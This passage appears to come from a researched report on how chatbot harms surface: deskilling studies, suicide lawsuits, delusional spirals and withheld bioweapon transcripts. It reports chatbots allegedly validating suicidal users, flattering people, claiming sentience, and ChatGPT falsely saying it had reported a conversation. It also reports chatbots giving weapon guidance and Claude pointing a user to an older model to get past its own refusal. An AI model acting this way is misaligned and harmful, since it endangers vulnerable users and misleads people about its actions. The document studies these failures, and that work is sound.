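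A narrowing of opinion would be even harder to see, because it is a property of a whole population. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot about a proposed tax, and it gives all of them the same two good arguments on each side. Each answer is fair, and a fact checker who examined them one by one would find nothing wrong. But people who would otherwise have heard a dozen different arguments from friends and newspapers may end up thinking about the tax in the same way. The average opinion could stay the same, so researchers would have to measure how much opinions vary among people with and without the chatbot.

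### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from doctors and does not involve chatbots. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who were accustomed to this help performed without it.

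*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

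No patient or doctor could have reported this from a single examination. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees what looks like a healthy bowel, and the patient goes home reassured. If cancer develops years later, neither can tell whether the doctor would have found the adenoma before AI arrived.

But the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so the detection rate could have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in patients, the season, or a decline that had already begun. With only three months of data before and after AI was introduced, the researchers could not rule these out.

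A longer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. These are easier to record than procedures that find adenomas, because no laboratory test is needed.

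| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before using it. For the experienced doctors, the closest match to those in Poland, the odds of finding a polyp after losing AI were 0.93 times the odds before using it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but a smaller loss of skill would be consistent with both studies.

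All the doctors in the Norwegian study went through the phases in the same order, so the inexperienced ones may have improved through practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study's thousands of colonoscopies are also less informative than they seem, because the question is whether doctors lose skill and only 13 doctors took part.

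Using a chatbot to write or program may affect skills differently, and most users have much less data for comparing their skills before and after. Hospitals routinely record detection rates, but hardly anyone has a record of how well they wrote reports or checked calculations before they started using a chatbot.

### The case that these effects are small or harmless

The results so far give some support to people who are unworried. The average effects are small, several are indistinguishable from zero, and the experienced doctors in Norway kept their skills. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of studies of older people, includes ten studies that measured loneliness before and after people used a conversational system. None found that it got worse, and some found large improvements. But these studies compare people with their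 earlier selves, so they have the same weakness as the average fall in loneliness in the MIT trial. People who join a study when they feel especially lonely may improve without any help.

Self-selection probably explains much of the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Elizabeth Dunn and Dunnigan Folk followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory,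 which is reasonable because the results depended on the measure used.

The deactivation trial is a more direct test. If more time with AI caused more loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between daily use and the benefit of stopping, although people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did gain more. Users estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates may have obscured a real relationship.

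One good reply to the reassuring view is that the trials were short. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, twice, about 12 months apart. People who stayed heavily involved with the chatbots had slightly lower well-being at the end, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so it cannot establish which came first.

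The other reply is that results may depend on how a chatbot behaves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real social interactions. By the end, participants were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. In a separate choice between response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood. An average across all chatbots could therefore show no harm even if one popular chatbot is harmful.

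*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider research, describes dependence and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects across a population. That seems fair. The trials make a large average harm within a month unlikely, but they provide little evidence about a year of use or a harm that affects one person in 100. Slow benefits are just as hard for users to notice as slow harms, so a lack of public complaints is weak evidence either way.

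### Studies that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to use chatbots or go without, follow them for at least a year, and include enough people to detect a small difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, it would need about 29,400 people to finish. If 20% dropped out, as in the deactivation trial, it would need to start with nearly 37,000. Many people would refuse to give up AI for a year, and those who agreed might differ from other users.

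Researchers could instead encourage a random half of the participants to use AI more, for example with free subscriptions, and let everyone choose how much to use it. This is easier for participants, but it weakens the comparison. If the offer changed the behaviour of only one person in five, a difference of one percentage point would shrink to 0.2 points, and the trial would need about 356,000 people in each group.

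Chatbot companies could run such large trials most easily. OpenAI already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different users in its A/B tests, and 29,400 people are a tiny fraction of its audience. A company could give a new memory feature or a warmer personality to a random group several months before everyone else, and ask both groups about their friendships, mood and sleep. It would need to ask because it can count messages that suggest dependence but cannot see users' lives outside the chat. Such a trial would measure the effect of the feature, though not of chatbots as a whole.

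To study effects on skills, researchers could randomly choose which doctors receive AI first and regularly test all of them without it. Recruiting more doctors would help more than recording more procedures from each. Even a large trial would contain too few cases of rare and severe outcomes, so to study those, researchers would need health records like the ones that helped expose the dangers of Vioxx. Those records showed which patients had taken the drug, but medical records seldom include chatbot use, so somebody would have to collect that information separately, with patients' consent.

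Chatbots also change faster than drugs. The chemical in a Vioxx tablet was the same in 2004 as in 1999, but a company may replace a model several times during a one-year trial. A trial comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would still be informative, because participants would move to each new version as other users do. But the results of a trial of one model's personality might come out after the company had withdrawn the model.

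## Private harm to vulnerable users that surfaces through lawsuits

In "tell", the last step of the discovery chain, somebody who knows about a fault makes it public. Users who received GPT-4o's absurd compliments could do this in a minute. A person in a suicidal crisis is much less likely to post the conversation, and if that person dies, the only copies may be on a locked phone and on the company's servers.

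The public has learned of several such deaths because relatives sued. The complaints that opened these lawsuits contain allegations, and no court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths. But complaints often quote private conversations that the public would probably never have seen otherwise.

### Four deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, on 22 October. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, she alleges that the conversations were sexually explicit and that the chatbot appeared to normalise her son's suicidal thoughts when he mentioned them.

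Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation, expecting to find it in his messages or web searches. They found months of conversations with ChatGPT, and sued OpenAI on 26 August. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their allegation that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, if the death had any identifiable cause.

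Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to solve computer problems. She died by suicide on 2 July 2025, and her mother sued on 11 June 2026. The complaint, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times between January 2024 and her death, and that OpenAI never alerted a crisis service or her family. Hamit (2026), reporting for Anadolu Agency, adds that ChatGPT allegedly referred her to emergency services at first but later discouraged her from using crisis lines.

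Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his family's account. He had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult, because he wanted to avoid anything harmful. His family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot led him towards much darker ideas about life and death. They say that on 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody. LBCI, a Lebanese broadcaster, reported the lawsuit on 16 October.

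| Person | Chatbot | Death | Lawsuit filed or reported | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer | Character.AI | 28 February 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 237 |
| Adam Raine | ChatGPT | 11 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 137 |
| Alice Carrier | ChatGPT | 2 July 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 344 |
| Mathias Habib | ChatGPT | 22 April 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 177 |

The average lag is 224 days, or just over seven months, but other cases vary widely. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, died in the autumn of 2025. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes his mother's suit, which was before a California court by January 2026. Sam Nelson, 19, died in May 2025 after combining drugs and alcohol, allegedly on ChatGPT's advice. His parents sued almost a year later, on 12 May 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming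 chatbot gave advice* (2026).

These figures understate the detection lag if the chatbot was already doing harm before the death. If the allegations about Carrier are right, ChatGPT first mishandled her suicidal thoughts sometime after January 2024, so up to 29 months passed before the public learned about it. However, her mother's suit did not reveal a new kind of fault, since the Raine complaint had made similar allegations ten months earlier.

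Recent deaths are also missing from the record. If somebody died on 1 September 2026 and their family took as long to sue as Carrier's mother did, the suit would not appear until August 2027. Having few complaints about the newest models is therefore weak evidence that they are safer. California generally gives relatives two years to bring a wrongful-death suit, so longer lags would rarely appear in the record.

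OpenAI often replies that the version of ChatGPT involved is no longer available. Its spokesperson said this about both Carrier's and Nelson's conversations, called their deaths heartbreaking, and added that the company had continued to strengthen its safeguards with help from mental health experts. If the safeguards have improved, that matters to current users. But without access to the old version, nobody outside the company can repeat the conversations to see whether it behaved as the families allege.

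Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired in February 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* Habib died two months after the model was retired, so if his family's allegations are right, retiring it did not remove the problem.

### Cases that never become a complaint

Nobody can sue over a chatbot's role in a death until someone suspects it. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona that she called Harry. RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits* (2026) recounts that neither her parents nor her therapist knew, and that her parents found the conversations only in July. If a person lives alone and has no close relatives, there may be nobody to look. A friend who finds the conversations usually can't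 bring a wrongful-death suit in California, which reserves that right mainly for spouses, children and other heirs.

Relatives also have to unlock the device, and some may never get past the passcode. Lebanese police examined Habib's device, and his family told Focal News that they were left without information for three months, about half the time between his death and the lawsuit (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

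The conversations may no longer exist by the time a lawsuit is filed. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that do not appear in a user's history, and OpenAI says it normally erases deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. A user who is ashamed of a conversation or wants to hide it from family has reason to delete it. Relatives who find an empty history cannot tell whether the person confided in ChatGPT.

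Survivors usually still have access to their chatbot accounts, but many have reasons to keep quiet. A lawsuit would put their name beside a description of their delusions or suicidal thoughts, where an employer could find it, and people still in crisis would struggle to hire a lawyer. Some survivors do sue. The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports on seven suits filed on 6 November 2025, four concerning deaths and three concerning living people. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced two more on behalf of survivors, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, and described both as recovering.

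We can roughly estimate how underrepresented survivors are in the lawsuits. The seven suits and the Raine case together concern five deaths and three survivors. The New York Times investigation described earlier identified nearly 50 people who had crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom three died. That is 1.7 deaths per survivor in the lawsuits and about 0.06 in the newspaper's list. If both groups came from the same population, the odds of a lawsuit were about 26 times higher after a death than after a crisis the person survived. The true figure could be much lower, because reporters find survivors more easily than they find cases that ended in death.

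Families then need a lawyer willing to take the case. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, so they have reason to prefer cases with severe harm, a clear transcript and a defendant with money. Someone harmed by a free model running on their own computer may have no company worth suing. Law firms also look for clients. Edelson (2026), which represents the Raines, publishes a list of its AI cases and describes who may have a claim. This can reveal hidden cases, but mostly ones that resemble those already in court.

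Where a family lives also affects whether harm surfaces through a lawsuit. Carrier's mother is Canadian, and Habib's parents are the first plaintiffs from the Middle East in the California proceedings, according to Focal News. Foreign families can therefore sue there, but they have to know this is possible and find an American lawyer, who may not be able to read the language of the transcript.

Suppose a case must pass five stages to become a lawsuit: suspicion, access, a surviving log, a willing plaintiff and a willing lawyer. If 80% of the remaining cases passed each stage, about one in three would become a lawsuit. If only half did, one in 32 would. The same 33 lawsuits could represent about 100 cases or more than 1,000, and nobody has measured the actual pass rates.

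### How far the cases have got

In November 2025 lawyers asked for a single judge to oversee eight California cases against OpenAI, to avoid repeating the same work in several courts. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026. By then four more cases had arrived, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists all 12. In June, Carrier's lawyers said OpenAI faced 18 similar suits in the proceeding, and Focal News put the total at 33 on 1 December. The number has almost tripled in ten months, but some of the newer suits concern older events, so this growth does not show that harm is becoming more common.

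OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's parents opposed it. The judge paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, which also stopped new requests to compel a party to hand over documents. The pause matters to the public because lawsuits can force a company to reveal what it knew. In their petition, the lawyers expect terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees. Depending on what the court keeps confidential, the public could learn far more from this evidence than from the complaints.

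The coordinated cases do not appear to have produced any ruling on whether ChatGPT caused harm. One major dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a claimant can win by proving that a product defect caused the harm, without proving that the maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this rule would not apply.

The Character.AI litigation got slightly further in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's main claims to proceed. Lawyers disagree about what this decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* considers it still an open question whether a chatbot is one. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, and she ruled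 before anyone had tested the evidence, which may explain the disagreement.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (OpenClassActions, 2026) lists five, including Garcia's, and reports that the terms are confidential and that the companies did not admit liability. The families have good reasons to settle, but it means that no jury will examine the evidence in those cases.

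In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Representatives of both estates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI argued that his estate's federal suit should not proceed alongside the state suit on behalf of his mother. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument on 13 April 2026. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

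State governments have also begun to sue, which does not require a bereaved family to come forward. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October and Oregon on 17 November. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Oregon relies partly on tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its testers sent ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and the chatbot suggested no source of help in 25% of cases. Organised tests like this can measure a failure rate, which cannot be calculated from a collection of individual tragedies.

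### What a complaint can prove

Complaints are most reliable about what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI normally holds the original conversation, so it could quickly expose a lawyer who invented a quotation. Lawyers who sign a complaint in California also certify that its factual claims are supported by evidence or are likely to be after further investigation. One authentic transcript is enough to show that a version of ChatGPT could give the responses it contains.

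The Raine complaint quotes only passages that the family's lawyers selected. OpenAI states in its answer that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. This could be true even if every quotation in the complaint is accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give harmful advice in another. To judge how ChatGPT behaved overall, people would need the full conversations, which OpenAI gave to the court under seal.

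Some of what the public hears is also secondhand. Habib's family says that Lebanese investigators named his conversations with AI as a contributing factor in his death, and the family's lawyers say that the police found no family or emotional cause. Both accounts of the police's conclusions come from the side suing OpenAI. Legal documents contain ordinary mistakes too. The petition for coordination gives the age of Joshua Enneking, one of the people who died, as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, calls the petition helpful but warns that it is partisan.

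Similar complaints are not always independent evidence. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project brought all seven of the November 2025 suits and used many of the same arguments in each. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found long identical passages in the eight states' complaints, which have the same lawyers. Readers can treat each victim's transcript as separate evidence, but not each repetition of a claim about OpenAI's motives or testing.

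A lawsuit can also go ahead after prosecutors have found the evidence too weak for a related criminal case. Hindustan Times describes a suit by a North Carolina man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

Media scholar John Wihbey points out in a Northeastern Global News article, carried by Homeland Security News Wire, that causation is not easy to prove. Even a full transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, which carries a higher risk of suicide. Her mother's lawyers argue that this made her especially susceptible to ChatGPT's design. OpenAI could use the same diagnosis to argue that she was already in danger. Both could be right, and a jury may have to decide how much the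 conversations contributed.

The number of lawsuits also cannot show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the suicide rate among its users as a whole. According to the petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of these users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, there would be about 95 more deaths a year, nearly three times the number of coordinated lawsuits, and nobody could detect this from the complaints. A 1% fall would be just as hard to detect, because prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

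### Forums, newspapers and donated conversations

Lawsuits are the best-known source of these cases, but the press reported at least one earlier. In March 2023, about 19 months before Garcia sued Character.AI, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow had shown the newspaper the messages.

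Accounts of delusions linked to ChatGPT spread on forums in the spring of 2025. In late April a teacher started a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT induced psychosis". Her partner had come to believe that the chatbot was giving him the answers to the universe. Other people replied with similar stories. *Rolling Stone* published an article about such cases on 4 May, nearly four months before the Raine suit, and the *New York Times* published its own in June. Around the same time Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had been through a similar crisis, founded a support group called the Human Line Project.

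Public probing therefore did reveal this fault, though mostly through relatives and partners rather than the affected users. Delusions are often visible to other people. A man who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission may tell his family so, and they can then recognise the problem and connect it to ChatGPT without seeing a transcript. Suicidal thoughts are much easier to hide. This may explain why the delusions came to light on forums months before the first lawsuit against OpenAI, while many of the conversations about suicide came to light only after a death.

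A family can publicise a death without suing. Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described her daughter's conversations in a New York Times essay on 18 August 2025, eight days before the Raines filed their complaint. She had the skill and the willingness to write for a national newspaper, both of which most bereaved parents lack.

Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media before he killed his mother, but nobody who saw them prevented the deaths. The Wall Street Journal used the videos to report on the case later in August, more than three months before the first lawsuit. Soelberg saw the conversations as confirmation that he was right. Posts like these can spread without any viewer treating them as reports of a fault, particularly if the audience is small or takes them for an eccentric hobby.

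Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery, gave the New York Times his entire conversation with ChatGPT. The newspaper published its analysis in August 2025, three months before he sued OpenAI. When Brooks realised that he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it had done so, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied the transcript, found that it could not. A user who believed that answer might not have contacted anyone else.

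Researchers have since collected complete conversations from more people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

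The study is better evidence of how such conversations develop than a legal complaint is, because the researchers could count ordinary and helpful messages as well as harmful ones. It cannot show whether the claims of sentience kept people talking or whether long conversations made those claims more likely. It also cannot show how common these crises are, since everyone in it had already reported harm. To take part, a person had to survive, keep the log, come to see the conversations as harmful and hand over hundreds or thousands of intimate messages to strangers. Someone who still believes what the chatbot told them is unlikely to take part, and their case will probably not appear in a forum, a newspaper or a court either unless a worried relative speaks up.

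## Dangerous capabilities that finders do not publish

Some people could easily post what they found but decide not to, so the last step of the discovery chain, telling others, depends on willingness as well as ability. A finder has good reason to hesitate if a chatbot has just explained how to make a biological weapon, because users spread news of a fault by copying one another's screenshots and prompts. If a screenshot contains a workable plan for an attack, each copy could help an attacker.

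Finders keep quiet for different reasons, so a remedy that persuades one of them to speak may do nothing for another.

| Finder | Reason for silence | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testing a chatbot independently | Publishing could help someone cause harm | A safe way to report the fault |
| Tester hired by the company | A confidentiality agreement | The company's permission |
| Researcher without a contract | Fear of a ban or a lawsuit | A promise of protection |
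| Person planning harm | A fix would end the chatbot's help | Probably nothing |
| Ordinary user | No way to tell whether the answer is correct | An expert's opinion |

### What the experts withheld

In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with it. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, the Star's reprint, opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. Relman says that in the summer of 2025 the chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen more dangerous and how to attack people with it, and that it answered questions he had not thought to ask.

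Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name or other specifics, in case they inspired an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Ordinary readers lose almost nothing by not knowing the pathogen, but without the company's name they cannot avoid the product or question its maker. Relman says the company added some safeguards after his tests, but that he thought them insufficient. The public learned of the episode eight to eleven months after it happened.

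Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic and regularly probes the leading chatbots. He gave the Times conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others he considered too dangerous to share. Another scientist had asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a dangerous virus and received 8,000 words of instructions. He thought the instructions contained errors but could still have helped someone considerably. He spoke only anonymously because he feared reprisals in his profession, and no agreement with an AI company could prevent those.

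The companies disputed that these conversations gave real help. Google's own biologists judged that the Gemini chats Esvelt had shared contained only harmless, publicly available information, and a spokesperson said its newest models no longer answered the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said the ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its article is just as critical of Google and Anthropic.

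### Hundreds of questions about poisons and weapons

Relman and Esvelt were testing chatbots and wanted the companies to fix them. Other people who get such answers may want the chatbots left unfixed. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the Journal's report to 25 July, about a year after the questions began.

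Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that the Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations, and people familiar with the matter said the experts found some of the answers accurate. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. It suspended the users' accounts but did not tell the authorities. The company also said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information.

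Insiders also described OpenAI's internal decisions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* recounts that the company classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. That concern is legitimate, but no user could have learned by talking to ChatGPT how the company weighed it against the risk.

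Other users were very unlikely to come across these answers by accident. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation. If 500 people each asked ten such questions in a year, their questions would make up about one in 180 million prompts. The people who received the answers were therefore almost the only outsiders who could have reported them.

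Some of those people may have been curious or testing the safeguards. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and people familiar with those conversations told the Journal that it was unclear which attempts were real. But one person who had asked ChatGPT about a poison later wrote that he intended to kill his parents. Someone with that aim has no reason to complain that ChatGPT answered. Police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor they accused of planning an attack for the Islamic State group. An investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information that was already online. The public learned about the chatbots' part in this case from the police, and about the hundreds of users from insiders.

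### Why users cannot judge such answers

An ordinary user who asked the same questions in good faith could not tell whether the answer would work, and testing it in a laboratory would be dangerous and probably illegal. If the user posted the answer, most readers could not judge it either, so an alarming answer full of mistakes could spread widely while an accurate one in dull technical language attracted no attention.

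The Times showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, and the opinions it published differ in emphasis. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus from instructions, and compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He was more worried about experienced people using AI.

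These views are compatible, because the same answer can be useless to a beginner and valuable to a specialist. A company can correctly say that an answer would not enable most people to do harm even if, as a critic says, it would help a few. Some research supports Palacios's doubt about amateurs. One study, which AI companies helped fund, found that chatbots can teach novices certain laboratory skills but are not especially helpful with the whole range of work needed to make a virus.

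OpenAI has been unsure how dangerous its own products are, even with far more evidence than a user with one transcript has. When it released ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes that statement and reports that the system answered four out of ten questions correctly on a difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model.

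*Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes OpenAI's finding that someone would have to question a chatbot for weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If so, one frightening answer or one refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous a chatbot is. The danger could lie in hundreds of modest answers about equipment, suppliers and failed experiments, none of which would be worth posting alone.

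### Information hazards

Esvelt did not share some of his chats because he worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Wrong instructions fall outside this definition, but a finder who cannot tell whether instructions are wrong has to be as cautious with them as with correct ones.

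Bostrom notes that specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without details. He also describes an attention hazard, in which people increase a risk just by pointing to something already known. An attacker has many possibilities to consider, and anyone who singles out the most promising ones saves him much of the search.

This weakens the companies' argument that their chatbots only repeated public information. A library contains thousands of papers on pathogens but doesn't rank them for someone who wants to do damage, as Gemini did when Esvelt asked about threats to farm animals. This also means that a finder can't make a post safe just by cutting the instructions. An attacker who read a post naming only the chatbot and the subject would still know where to ask and what to ask about.

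Esvelt was concerned about sharing dangerous information long before he tested chatbots. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses an experiment in which scientists built a pox virus from pieces of DNA. The experiment harmed nobody, but he worried that news articles had explained its implications to people who would not have worked them out alone. He warns that one well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release dangerous information, and he deliberately leaves out some citations that would have supported his argument.

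In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages people with bad intentions relative to those with good ones. For a chatbot, this might mean giving the developer the full transcript while telling the public only which product failed, roughly how serious the failure was and whether the developer has fixed it.

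A transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous instructions can reveal both the method that got it to answer and the answer itself. The method may stop working once the developer changes the model, but the answer remains true whatever the developer does. In software security, finders often wait until a flaw is fixed and then publish everything. A biologist who waited for a fix could perhaps publish the method, but the instructions would still be as dangerous as before.

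Even the method may stay useful longer than the finder expects. Esvelt says that Anthropic adjusted Claude to refuse questions about one threat to agriculture. When the Times asked about it, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which discussed the subject in detail. Anthropic said it deliberately offers older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information. Openly available models are a harder case because their developers cannot recall copies. Pearl notes that anyone with a powerful enough computer can run one and that people know how to remove its refusals.

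### When many people can publish

A finder who stays silent cannot stop other finders from publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any of several people could take an action that affects everyone. They assume that these people all want what is best for the public but make independent errors in judging it. If any one of them can publish, the person most optimistic about publication decides for the group.

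Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance that one person wrongly publishes is:

**p = 1 − F(−V)**

The formula for the chance of meeting a rare fault, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n people meets it, if each independently has chance p.

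If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, each person has a 16% chance of making the mistake.

| People who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With 20 finders, the harmful information almost certainly comes out, even though nobody in this example is reckless or selfish. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should demand stronger reasons before they act. If publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and its value varies as much as the errors in people's estimates, two people should each publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. They could also discuss the decision, although this may spread the information that some of them want to keep secret.

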